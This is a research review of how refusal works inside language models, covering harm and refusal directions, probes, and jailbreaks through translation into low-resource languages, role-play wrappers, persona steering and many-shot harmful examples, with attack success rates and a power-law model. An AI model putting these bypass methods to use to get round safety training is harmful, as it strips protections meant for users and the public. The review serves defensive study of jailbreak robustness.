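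The evidence for the harmfulness direction is also uneven across models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran a version of the same test on newer models. Adding the direction reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B. It initially reversed 23% from Llama-3.1-8B, but none in a rerun that controlled the size of the edit and compared it with random directions. The separation between the two directions also varies with depth. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B were closely aligned in the middle layers and diverged in later ones, though they found distinct directions in all five model families tested.

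If a model's harm and refusal signals are separate, it can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found this for some jailbreaks, where the refusal signal was weak but the harm signal remained strong. Chowdhury and colleagues report a similar pattern for role-play. The model's representations of harmful requests and their harmless counterparts differed clearly at the request itself, but less at the assistant-start tokens. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests barely changed its harm signal.

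The harm signal may therefore be useful when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and tested it on persuasive prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2. The detector identified 75% of them as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognize unsafe content, identified 17.8%.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Such a detector is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a prompt from a model's activations. Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

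A high probe score shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two sets of prompts, but that information may have little to do with harm. In an exploratory LessWrong post, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace followed harm probes through the training of Olmo 3 7B. The probes scored about 0.9 even at the start, when the model's weights were close to random and it could not have learned what harm was. This is probably because harmful and harmless prompts tend to contain different words, and even a random network gives different words different vectors.

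When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rephrase the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. They rose again during training, and the finished model scored well on the rephrased prompts. This suggests that the model eventually acquired a representation of harm that went beyond particular words, though a high score on ordinary prompts alone would not have shown this. A stricter check would fit the probe on direct requests and test it on wrapped requests and their harmless counterparts.

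Even a probe that does track harm cannot show that this information affects whether the model refuses. A model's activations probably also reveal how long a prompt is, but that doesn't mean length affects refusal. Only an intervention can test whether information in the activations has an effect. Adding a large vector can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the vector's supposed meaning, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same size, as the failed rerun on Llama shows. Swapping activations between two real prompts is usually more convincing, because the model produces both sets of values by itself.

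### What does the refusal decision depend on?

Reblitz-Richardson used swaps of this kind to examine whether refusal draws on a model's broader moral knowledge. The study covers four open models, but most of the evidence comes from Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training.

Reblitz-Richardson first computed three moral directions by comparing morally loaded text with neutral text from three datasets. One pair contrasts a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist with a driver who slows down for a traffic light. In Olmo, these directions formed early in pretraining, and at step 1,000 they already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with the directions at the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757, and later training barely changed them.

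Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism, while moral knowledge comes from pretraining. To find a possible precursor to the finished model's refusal direction, Reblitz-Richardson compared the base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the refusal direction, while 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070, so the base model did contain a weak precursor. But the two directions are about 81 degrees apart, and they did not move closer together late in pretraining.

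Other evidence suggests more continuity. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models already refused many harmful requests, and refusal directions from chat models also worked in the base models. Maruyama and Pace found that harm directions from late in Olmo's pretraining had a modest effect on refusal in the finished model, though directions from after post-training had a much stronger one. A low cosine similarity shows that the main direction changed, but part of the mechanism may have existed before post-training.

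The causal test used 42 pairs of matched requests, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. In an illustrative pair, one request is for help embezzling an employer's funds and the other is for help managing them honestly. While the model processed one request, Reblitz-Richardson replaced activations that feed into its decision with those from the other request, and measured the change in two signals. One was the model's refusal signal, and the other tracked whether the model was about to approve or disapprove of something.

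Reblitz-Richardson then limited the swap to moral content, using 1, 3, 8 or 16 moral directions. The table gives the percentage of the full swap's effect that each limited swap reproduced.

| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 46 | 27 |
| 8 | 59 | 22 |
| 16 | 66 | 24 |

As the swap included more moral content, its effect on judgment kept growing, but its effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, about as much as any of the moral swaps. Reblitz-Richardson infers that Olmo's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and make little use of the model's other moral information.

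That would be an example of information that a probe can find but refusal does not use. It would also help explain why refusal generalizes poorly. If a new presentation weakened the narrow signal, the model might answer even though it could tell, when asked, that the act was wrong. Reblitz-Richardson did not test reworded or wrapped requests, so this remains a hypothesis.

The result is also tentative. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgment and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The harm direction explained only about a third of the effect on refusal. The test also measured an internal signal rather than actual refusals, which were rare. On a separate set of requests that became gradually more harmful, Olmo refused only about 17% of those at the most harmful level.

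Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. In a similar swap at one of its middle layers, moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on much broader moral information. Removing its refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, whereas the same edit left Olmo's judgments almost unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two, but its test used only 19 pairs and was inconclusive. For the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson has only correlational evidence of dependence on harm.

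Reblitz-Richardson treats the test on Olmo as the only full causal test and uses the other models to check how far its result extends. Since Llama's result differs, the narrow harm signal may come from how Olmo was trained rather than from refusal training in general.

### The same request in another language

Translation is a useful test of recognition because it can change every word of a request while keeping its intent. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 other languages and measured how often models complied. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

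| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Refusal carried over well to German, less well to Korean and badly to Yoruba, a West African language that is scarce in training data.

Wang and colleagues found that a model's refusals rely on a shared mechanism across languages, including Yoruba. When they removed the English refusal direction, compliance rose in every language. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also brought compliance close to or above 90% in the other languages where refusal had been reliable. In Yoruba, where Gemma already complied 57% of the time, removing the English direction raised compliance to 87%, so the refusals it had still been making relied on the same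 direction. The researchers computed each direction using only harmful prompts that the model was already inclined to refuse, so they showed only that refusals share a direction across languages when they occur.

A shared direction may also help explain why the multilingual safety training by Neuwinger and colleagues improved resistance in languages missing from the training data, but it doesn't explain why refusal fails in the first place. Wang and colleagues argue that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so the signal that should activate refusal is too weak even though the refusal mechanism is available.

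In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) examined this failure in 18 languages, using 385 harmful prompts and a harmless counterpart for each. They divided the languages into four tiers by the amount of available training data and tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate for translated prompts averaged about 8% in the tier with the most data, which includes English and Spanish, and over 70% in the two tiers with the least.

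Their probes suggest two different causes for the failures to refuse. In the third tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, probes could still identify harmful prompts, with an AUC of at least 0.85, yet attacks on Qwen in Swahili succeeded 96% of the time. Ifebi and colleagues argue that the models represented the harm in these languages, but in a form that didn't sufficiently activate the refusal direction. In the lowest tier, the harm signal itself seemed to break down. Probe performance for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in the later layers, and Llama's rate of failing to refuse harmful prompts was 100% in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu.

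The evidence for a breakdown is fairly direct, because even a probe trained on Yoruba barely separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The argument about the third tier is weaker. Ifebi and colleagues trained a new probe for each language, and a Swahili probe may have succeeded partly by detecting Swahili words that appear only in the harmful prompts. They also did not edit activations to test whether a stronger harm signal would restore refusal. Their correlations across languages give that idea little support, because a stronger harm signal at the request went with a stronger refusal signal in Qwen but a weaker one in Llama and Aya, the third model.

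Both studies also count any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so the rates for low-resource languages probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. The same problem affects a more extreme test in *Minionese*, in which Ifebi and colleagues wrote Korean prompts in Latin letters and Llama failed to refuse 99% of them. They attribute this to the model losing the signal that a prompt is harmful, but it may have had trouble reading the prompts.

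## Why does role-play weaken refusal?

A role-play prompt can state a harmful request in plain English, so difficulty reading the request can't explain why the model stops refusing. The text around the request usually combines a persona (who the model should be), a scenario (what that character is doing and why the request comes up) and instructions for the answer (its content, format and rules).

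Early studies focused on the persona. In 2023, Shah and colleagues built prompts that give a model a character likely to go along with a particular kind of harm. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested 1,100 pairings of such a persona with a harmful question on three newer open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Between 0.5% and 4.5% of the models' answers were harmful when they received only the question, compared with 65.3% to 88.5% when the persona was in the system message.

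Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four wrappers that sound more professional, presenting the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Llama-3.1-8B refused 87.9% of AdvBench requests without a wrapper, 13.3% in the historical wrapper and 0.8% in the academic one. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B was tested with only the security exercise wrapper, where it refused 64.8% of requests, compared with 8.5% for the 8B model.

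### How the parts combine

Most of the wrapped prompts lacked the system message, so those comparisons partly measured the effect of losing it. In a separate experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues treated the system message the same way throughout and tested every combination of persona, scenario and instructions. The table shows the results for harmful requests as percentages, averaged over three models, two benchmarks and the four wrappers. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

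| Parts around the request | Refused | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 13.9 |
| Persona | 73.3 | 17.7 |
| Scenario | 64.0 | 19.3 |
| Instructions | 64.6 | 26.4 |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6 | 50.5 |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3 | 50.9 |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7 | 65.8 |
| All three | 4.4 | 80.2 |

No part of the wrapper has much effect by itself. If the separate effects added up, the model would have given harmful answers about 35% of the time with the full wrapper, but the actual rate was 80%. Adding the scenario to a bare request raised the rate by 5 percentage points, while adding it to a request that already had the instructions raised it by 39. A developer who tested each part separately would conclude that the model was fairly robust to all of them.

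The persona had the smallest effect on a bare request, only 4 points, which seems to conflict with the early persona studies. But Chowdhury and colleagues cast the model as a respectable professional, whereas the 2023 prompts described characters who already favored the harm in question, such as an extremist who promotes violence.

Models refused prompts with a persona and a scenario as often as prompts with a scenario and instructions, but they gave harmful answers 15 percentage points more often when the prompt included instructions. This could be because the instructions ask for concrete detail that a model might otherwise leave out.

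These rates depend on an automated judge, which marked about 16% of the answers as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that if all the uncertain labels were wrong in the least favorable way, the scenario and the instructions would each still increase harmful answers when the other was present, but the persona's contribution to the full wrapper could disappear or reverse. Each part was also tested as a whole block of text, so the experiment can't show which phrases matter.

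### Measuring the harm signal at two points

To find out what the wrapper changes inside a model, Chowdhury and colleagues examined activations at the request and at the assistant-start tokens. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless twins. Call this difference r when the requests have no wrapper and d when they do. The projection score measures how much of r survives in d:

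score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the wrapped difference is as strong along the original direction as it was before wrapping, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score "harmfulness retention" when measured at the request and "refusal transfer" when measured at the assistant-start tokens.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows the calculation.

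| | Request | Assistant-start tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful average, no wrapper | (5, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Harmless average, no wrapper | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Difference r | (4, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Harmful average, wrapped | (5, 4) | (2, 3) |
| Harmless average, wrapped | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Difference d | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Score | (3×4 + 2×2) / (4² + 2²) = 0.8 | (0×3 + 1×1) / (3² + 1²) = 0.1 |

The role-play wrapper barely affects the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the request tokens. At the assistant-start tokens, the difference shrinks in length from about 3.2 to 1 and turns away from its original direction, so the score falls to 0.1.

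The real scores were close to these. The next table gives the averages for AdvBench over the last quarter of each model's layers. It includes only requests that the model refused without a wrapper and separates those it answered in the wrapper from those it still refused.

| Model | Harmfulness retention, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
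| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | none kept |

Harmfulness retention was about the same whether or not the model still refused, but refusal transfer was two to three times higher when it did. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, and they propose that the model detects the harm in the request, but the signal is too weak by the start of the answer to cause a refusal. Scores were only about 0.3 even when the model refused, so role-play weakened the signal in those cases too, though apparently not enough to prevent the refusal.

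The pattern held on HarmBench, in Llama-3.1-70B and for role-play prompts written by language models. It also appeared in Gemma, which had no system message in either condition, so removing that message can't be the whole explanation. Some groups of kept refusals were tiny, such as the four requests for Llama in the academic wrapper, but the gap in refusal transfer remained when the researchers excluded them.

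The result is less striking than it looks, for two reasons. First, these transformers process text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request cannot affect the activations at the request. Some of the high retention therefore comes from the architecture. Second, the score depends on a difference between two averages, which can shrink because wrapped harmful requests start to look harmless or because wrapped harmless requests start to look harmful. A shift in the harmless requests is plausible here because the wrappers present everything as a threat or an attack. When the harmless twins came with the security exercise's scenario and instructions, the judge labeled 31% of Llama's answers as harmful and only 14% as useful.

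### Editing the refusal back in

Chowdhury and colleagues then tested whether the activations at the assistant-start tokens influence refusal by editing them. In an exploratory test, they added back the missing difference, r − d. With the best choice of layer and strength, Llama again refused every AdvBench request that the wrapper had stopped it from refusing, in all four wrappers. Qwen3 again refused almost all such requests in the security exercise but almost none in the military briefing. These figures are optimistic because the researchers computed each edit from the same requests they tested it on and then reported the best setting.

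For a stricter test, they fixed the layers and strengths in advance and used 258 requests that had not been used to compute the edits. They started from prompts with a scenario and instructions but no persona, and shifted the activations towards their average with the scenario removed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers and two layers.

| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless twins |
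|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

The edits restored refusals in all four models, so activations at these tokens influence whether a model refuses. But in Gemma, refusals of harmless twins rose more than refusals of harmful requests, so the edit mainly made the model refuse more often in general. Only Qwen3's edit left refusals of harmless twins almost unchanged, and it also increased refusals of harmful requests the least.

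A similar edit for the instructions cut harmful answers by 11 to 35 points. When the prompt also contained a persona, most edits became much weaker. The scenario edit, for example, had no effect on Qwen3 and reduced Llama's harmful answers by only 14 points, although it still worked well on Gemma. Of the 258 test requests, 230 had already appeared in earlier analyses that may have guided the choice of layers.

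The most detailed findings cover only Llama-3.1-8B in the security-exercise wrapper. The researchers replaced the outputs of small parts of the model with outputs recorded from the same request without the scenario or without the instructions. Using the outputs recorded without the scenario for three attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention module) in layer 15 cut harmful answers by 56 points. Doing the same for two random groups of three other heads did not reduce harmful answers. When the researchers used outputs recorded without the instructions, the largest reduction was 33 points, from the multilayer perceptron in layer 10.

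These swaps raised refusals of the harmless twins by less than one point. This result is less impressive because the values inserted for each twin came from a run in which Llama also answered it. The reverse swaps, which inserted the scenario's head outputs into a prompt without a scenario, had a weaker effect. They increased harmful answers by only 20 points, so these heads alone do not determine whether Llama refuses.

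It is still unclear what the heads respond to. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish prompts about carrying out an activity from prompts about analyzing it. Copying the heads' outputs from the first kind of prompt into the second reduced the rate of harmful answers by 44 to 59 points. But copying between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the rate, by as much as 25 points. The researchers also did not show that any of these edits worked by restoring refusal transfer.

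### Can a persona block refusal?

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, propose that a model can form a refusal signal and then fail to act on it. They computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing a model's activations under two kinds of system message, one telling it to answer everything fully and the other telling it to withhold information. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the model responded to 313 plainly worded harmful requests. They did not use role-play prompts.

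The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, in percent. Every row after the first includes the added persona.

| Edit | Refused | Bypass | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Refusal direction also added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 1.6 |
| Refusal direction also added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 24.6 | 9.9 |
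| Persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 46.0 | 52.1 |
| Persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 |

The persona direction almost eliminated refusals, but only 42% of the answers counted as bypasses, meaning that at least one of two automated judges found them harmful. Zhong and Li label another 56% degenerate and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic, but the category includes every answer that is neither a refusal nor a bypass. Some of these answers may have been readable but harmless, since the same edit left answers to 50 harmless questions fully coherent. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

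Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate in the late layers, after the model has computed its refusal. They base this on three findings. In Llama, the persona and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only −0.18, so one is not just the reverse of the other. Adding the refusal direction before the persona did not restore refusals, but adding it afterwards partly did. Removing the persona direction at layers 20 to 22 restored most refusals, while removing a random direction did not.

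The results by layer can't show where a persona described in a prompt would act, because Zhong and Li chose where the persona's influence began. They inserted it at layer 20, so removing it at layer 18 could have no effect, and removing it at layer 20 only undid the insertion. The partial recovery at layers 22 and 24 does show that the inserted vector influenced later computation.

Another possible explanation for the failed attempt to restore refusal at layer 14 is that adding the refusal direction there itself interfered with refusals. Removing the persona at layer 22 brought Llama's refusals back to 85.9%, but only to 31.9% when the researchers also added the refusal direction at layer 14. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may introduce a separate failure. The 95.8% bypass rate in the table is also doubtful, because one judge flagged nearly all of those answers as unsafe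 but another found almost no harmful information in them.

Whether the direction represents a persona is also debatable. Several of the contrasting system messages explicitly told the model to refuse, so the direction may partly encode answering rather than refusing. The low cosine similarity doesn't rule this out, because Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal have clearly different directions with nearly the same effect.

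### The assistant as one character among many

A pretrained language model can continue text in the voice of almost any character, and later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. To study how models represent this default, Lu and colleagues asked three models to play 275 roles, including consultants, ghosts and bards, and recorded the average activations while each role answered the same 240 questions. They then found the direction along which the roles differed most. In every model, fantastical characters were at one end, and roles such as reviewer and consultant were at the other, near the default assistant.

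The assistant axis is the models' average activations as the default assistant minus their average activations across all the roles they fully played. The axis seems to build on something that exists before chat training. When researchers shifted the activations of two base models, which have had no chat training, along the axis, the models' self-descriptions increasingly featured helpful human jobs, such as therapist or consultant.

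Pushing activations towards the assistant end of the axis also clearly reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, but it produced few additional refusals. The models mostly gave harmless answers instead. For example, when Llama-3.3-70B was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it recommended boycotts rather than sabotage. This suggests that a persona changes which answer seems appropriate, as well as removing refusals.

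Lu and colleagues also tested a gentler edit called activation capping, which steps in only when a model drifts too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the assistant axis and τ is a minimum value set close to the assistant's typical position. The edit raises h · v to τ if it is lower and otherwise changes nothing. Capping activations in several middle-to-late layers of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. Developers can also try to train a stable role into the weights.

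Distance from the assistant only partly explains why role-play weakens refusal. When Lu and colleagues assigned a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next, models further from the assistant end of the axis gave more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. In the models that Zhong and Li studied, the axis was also nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities between −0.06 and −0.12.

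### What role-play adds in other architectures

Role-play seems to do more than weaken refusal, because strengthening the refusal direction is often not enough to stop it. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested this in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, mainly on Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. When a detector flagged a prompt as harmful, they added the refusal direction throughout the answer. This cut attack success from 98% to 5% for prompts that dictate an agreeable opening, but only from 81.5% to 30% for role-play.

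With the edit, 169 of 200 role-play answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13, but some of them then helped anyway. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that the edit produces the opening words of a refusal, after which the model returns to character because the persona is still in the prompt. A test that checks only how an answer begins would count many of these answers as refusals.

They next measured the direction that the role-play wrapper adds to a harmful prompt and compared it with the refusal direction. In three models that aren't transformers (Falcon-Mamba, a newer version of it, and the recurrent model RWKV-6), the cosine similarity was −0.30, −0.30 and −0.49. The wrapper therefore pushes partly against refusal, but most of the change lies in other directions. On Falcon-Mamba, a simplified version of the edit shows that both parts matter:

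| Edit | Attack success under role-play (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5 |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0 |
| Suppress the persona direction | 79.5 |
| Both | 17.5 |

Removing the persona did almost nothing by itself, but it made the stronger refusal signal much more effective. However, the combined edit failed on RWKV-6 and on Zamba2, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers, and worked only partially on the transformer Mistral-7B, where role-play still succeeded 51% of the time.

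The comparison with transformers depends on where researchers read the activations. In the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the persona and refusal directions were largely aligned, with similarities of 0.65 and 0.74. In the output of the attention modules, before it joins the residual stream, the two directions were almost unrelated. A separate persona component therefore does not cleanly distinguish the architectures.

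### A weakened signal or a blocked one?

Chowdhury and colleagues' results suggest that role-play weakens the harm signal before it reaches the answer, leaving it too weak to produce a refusal. In Zhong and Li's account, the refusal signal forms normally, but the persona stops the model from expressing it. The remedy would be to strengthen the harm signal in the first case and to keep the persona from blocking the refusal in the second.

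The published measurements don't settle why role-play weakens refusal. The main refusal-transfer scores for Llama are averages over layers 24 to 31, which come after the layers where Zhong and Li place their gate, so a signal that formed normally in the middle layers and faded near layer 20 could give the same low scores. The residual-stream similarities in transformers might even suggest that the refusal signal stays strong under role-play. But Bosco and Srinivasan computed their refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, so it may partly detect sinister language in the role-play wrapper.

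A weakened signal currently seems the better explanation for actual role-play prompts, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the missing harmful-harmless difference at layer 10 restored refusals with the wrapper still in place, so the later layers were not blocking them completely. When Chowdhury and colleagues used automatically written role-play prompts and averaged over all layers, refusal transfer was still below 0.1 in three models, with no sign of a strong signal in the middle layers. Zhong and Li's results show that a large enough push in late layers can suppress refusal, but not that role-play produces such a push. Falcon-Mamba's disclaimers suggest that a model may also begin to refuse and then come back under the persona's influence as it writes.

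An experiment to separate the accounts would use real role-play wrappers and change the two signals independently. Swapping in all the activations from a direct request would not work, because that would restore the refusal signal and remove the persona at the same time. Researchers could instead restore only the refusal component in the middle layers, to the level it has for the same request without a wrapper, or remove only the persona component in the late layers. The two accounts predict different results:

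| Edit to a wrapped harmful request | If the signal is weakened | If the signal is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | Answers |
| Restore the refusal component | Refuses | Answers |
| Remove the persona component | Answers | Refuses |
| Both | Refuses | Refuses |

The researchers would also need to measure the refusal component at every layer before making any edit. If it is already weak in the middle layers, a late gate would have little to block. Harmless twins and random directions of the same size would again serve as controls, and judges would have to read complete answers.

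## What do examples in the prompt do to refusal, from a few to hundreds?

A role-play wrapper tells a model to behave differently. Examples placed before the request instead show an assistant already complying with others like it.

### A few examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind *Jailbroken*, ran an early test in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They paired each of 20 AdvBench requests with a harmful answer and placed up to 20 of these pairs before a new request. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench in percent. A dash marks a combination they did not run, mostly because the prompt would not fit in the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can process.

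| Harmful examples | Vicuna 7B | Llama-2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 12 | 43 | 1 |
| 10 | 87 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| 15 | 89 | – | 55 | 79 |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81 |

A single example had little effect. GPT-4 still refused nearly every request after five examples, but no longer did after ten. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench is repetitive, so some examples probably resembled the request that followed them. That resemblance can't fully explain the effect, because examples from AdvBench also raised GPT-4's compliance rate on HarmBench from 11% to 65%.

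Examples can also strengthen refusal. Some attacks use a second language model to keep rewriting the request. Starting the prompt with two examples of an assistant refusing cut the success rate of these attacks from 20% to 2% on GPT-4, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. Scores on general language tests hardly changed, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

Wei, Wang and colleagues then combined the two kinds of example on Vicuna, with the refusals first. Two refusals cut the attack's success rate from 8% to 1% when the prompt had one harmful example, but only from 87% to 56% when it had ten.

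Developers often put protective text in the system message, and examples can affect how well it works. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a role prompt, which describes the model as a safe assistant, with a task prompt, which describes safe answering as the model's task. They added either three harmless questions with answers or three refusals to each prompt, then tested the combinations on AdvBench requests inside six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

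| Model | Role prompt | + harmless examples | + refusals | Task prompt | + harmless examples | + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

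Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts by about 2 percentage points on average and weaken task prompts by 7 to 9. But only their task-prompt average includes the reasoning-mode model. Across all five models, harmless examples raised the role prompt's safety rate by 0.1 points, and examples of refusals lowered it by 0.9. Across all four benchmarks, examples slightly lowered the average safety rate with both kinds of prompt, though still more with the task prompt.

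It is therefore doubtful that the examples help with role prompts, but there is better evidence that they do harm with task prompts. That harm is surprising because even examples of refusal made some models refuse less reliably. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the examples draw attention away from the task instruction, but the safety rates alone aren't enough to test that explanation.

### From five examples to 256

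During 2023, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to up to 10 million, which made room for far more examples. Anil, Durmus and colleagues studied prompts containing hundreds of examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). They had a model without refusal training write harmful answers to harmful questions, shuffled the pairs, formatted them as one long dialogue and put the real request at the end.

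Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The table gives the percentage of responses to four kinds of request that a classifier judged harmful. The classifier agreed with about 98% of human labels.

| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
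| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Success with hundreds of examples varied across Anil and colleagues' tests, though they summarize their results as complete failure with 5 examples and consistent success with 256. After 256 examples of an assistant insulting its user, Claude insulted the user more than 90% of the time. With more than 128 examples, five models from four developers gave nearly 100% undesirable answers to yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits. For the harmful requests in the table, Claude refused between a quarter and three-fifths of the time after 205 examples, although its rate of compliance was still rising.

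A separate part of the team, using its own code, repeated the test on HarmBench. Prompts with 128 examples succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best of the other methods in HarmBench's published results.

GPT-4 had failed after far fewer examples in the earlier study. The two experiments used different models, requests and example answers, so they don't show how many examples it generally takes for refusal to fail.

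The variety of the examples also mattered. When the final request was about deception and every example was about discrimination, the attack failed. When the examples came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as when they were about deception. For most other categories, leaving out examples on the same topic as the request lowered the success rate, but the rate still rose with more examples. Varied examples can apparently establish a general pattern of compliance, while narrow ones may show only that the assistant answers one kind of question.

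### A power law for many-shot prompts

Success rates reveal little when an attack almost never works, because 0 successes in 100 attempts could mean a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to harmful answers written in advance. They found that it followed a simple formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C·n^(−α) + K

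| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(harmful answer) | The probability of a particular harmful answer, given the examples and the request |
| E | The average over many requests and sets of examples |
| n | The number of examples in the prompt |
| C | The starting resistance |
| α | The exponent, which sets how fast resistance falls as examples are added |
| K | The level that resistance approaches as the number of examples grows without limit |

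The left side is a measure of resistance. Because of the minus sign, it is high when the harmful answer is improbable and falls towards zero as the answer becomes certain. If K is 0, taking logs of both sides gives a straight line:

log(resistance) = log C − α·log n

On a graph with logarithmic axes, C therefore determines the line's intercept and α its steepness. The number of examples needed to bring resistance down to a threshold T is

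n = (C/T)^(1/α)

Suppose the threshold is 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% if the logs are natural. The table shows three invented cases.

| C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 10² = 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 20² = 400 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10⁴ = 10,000 |

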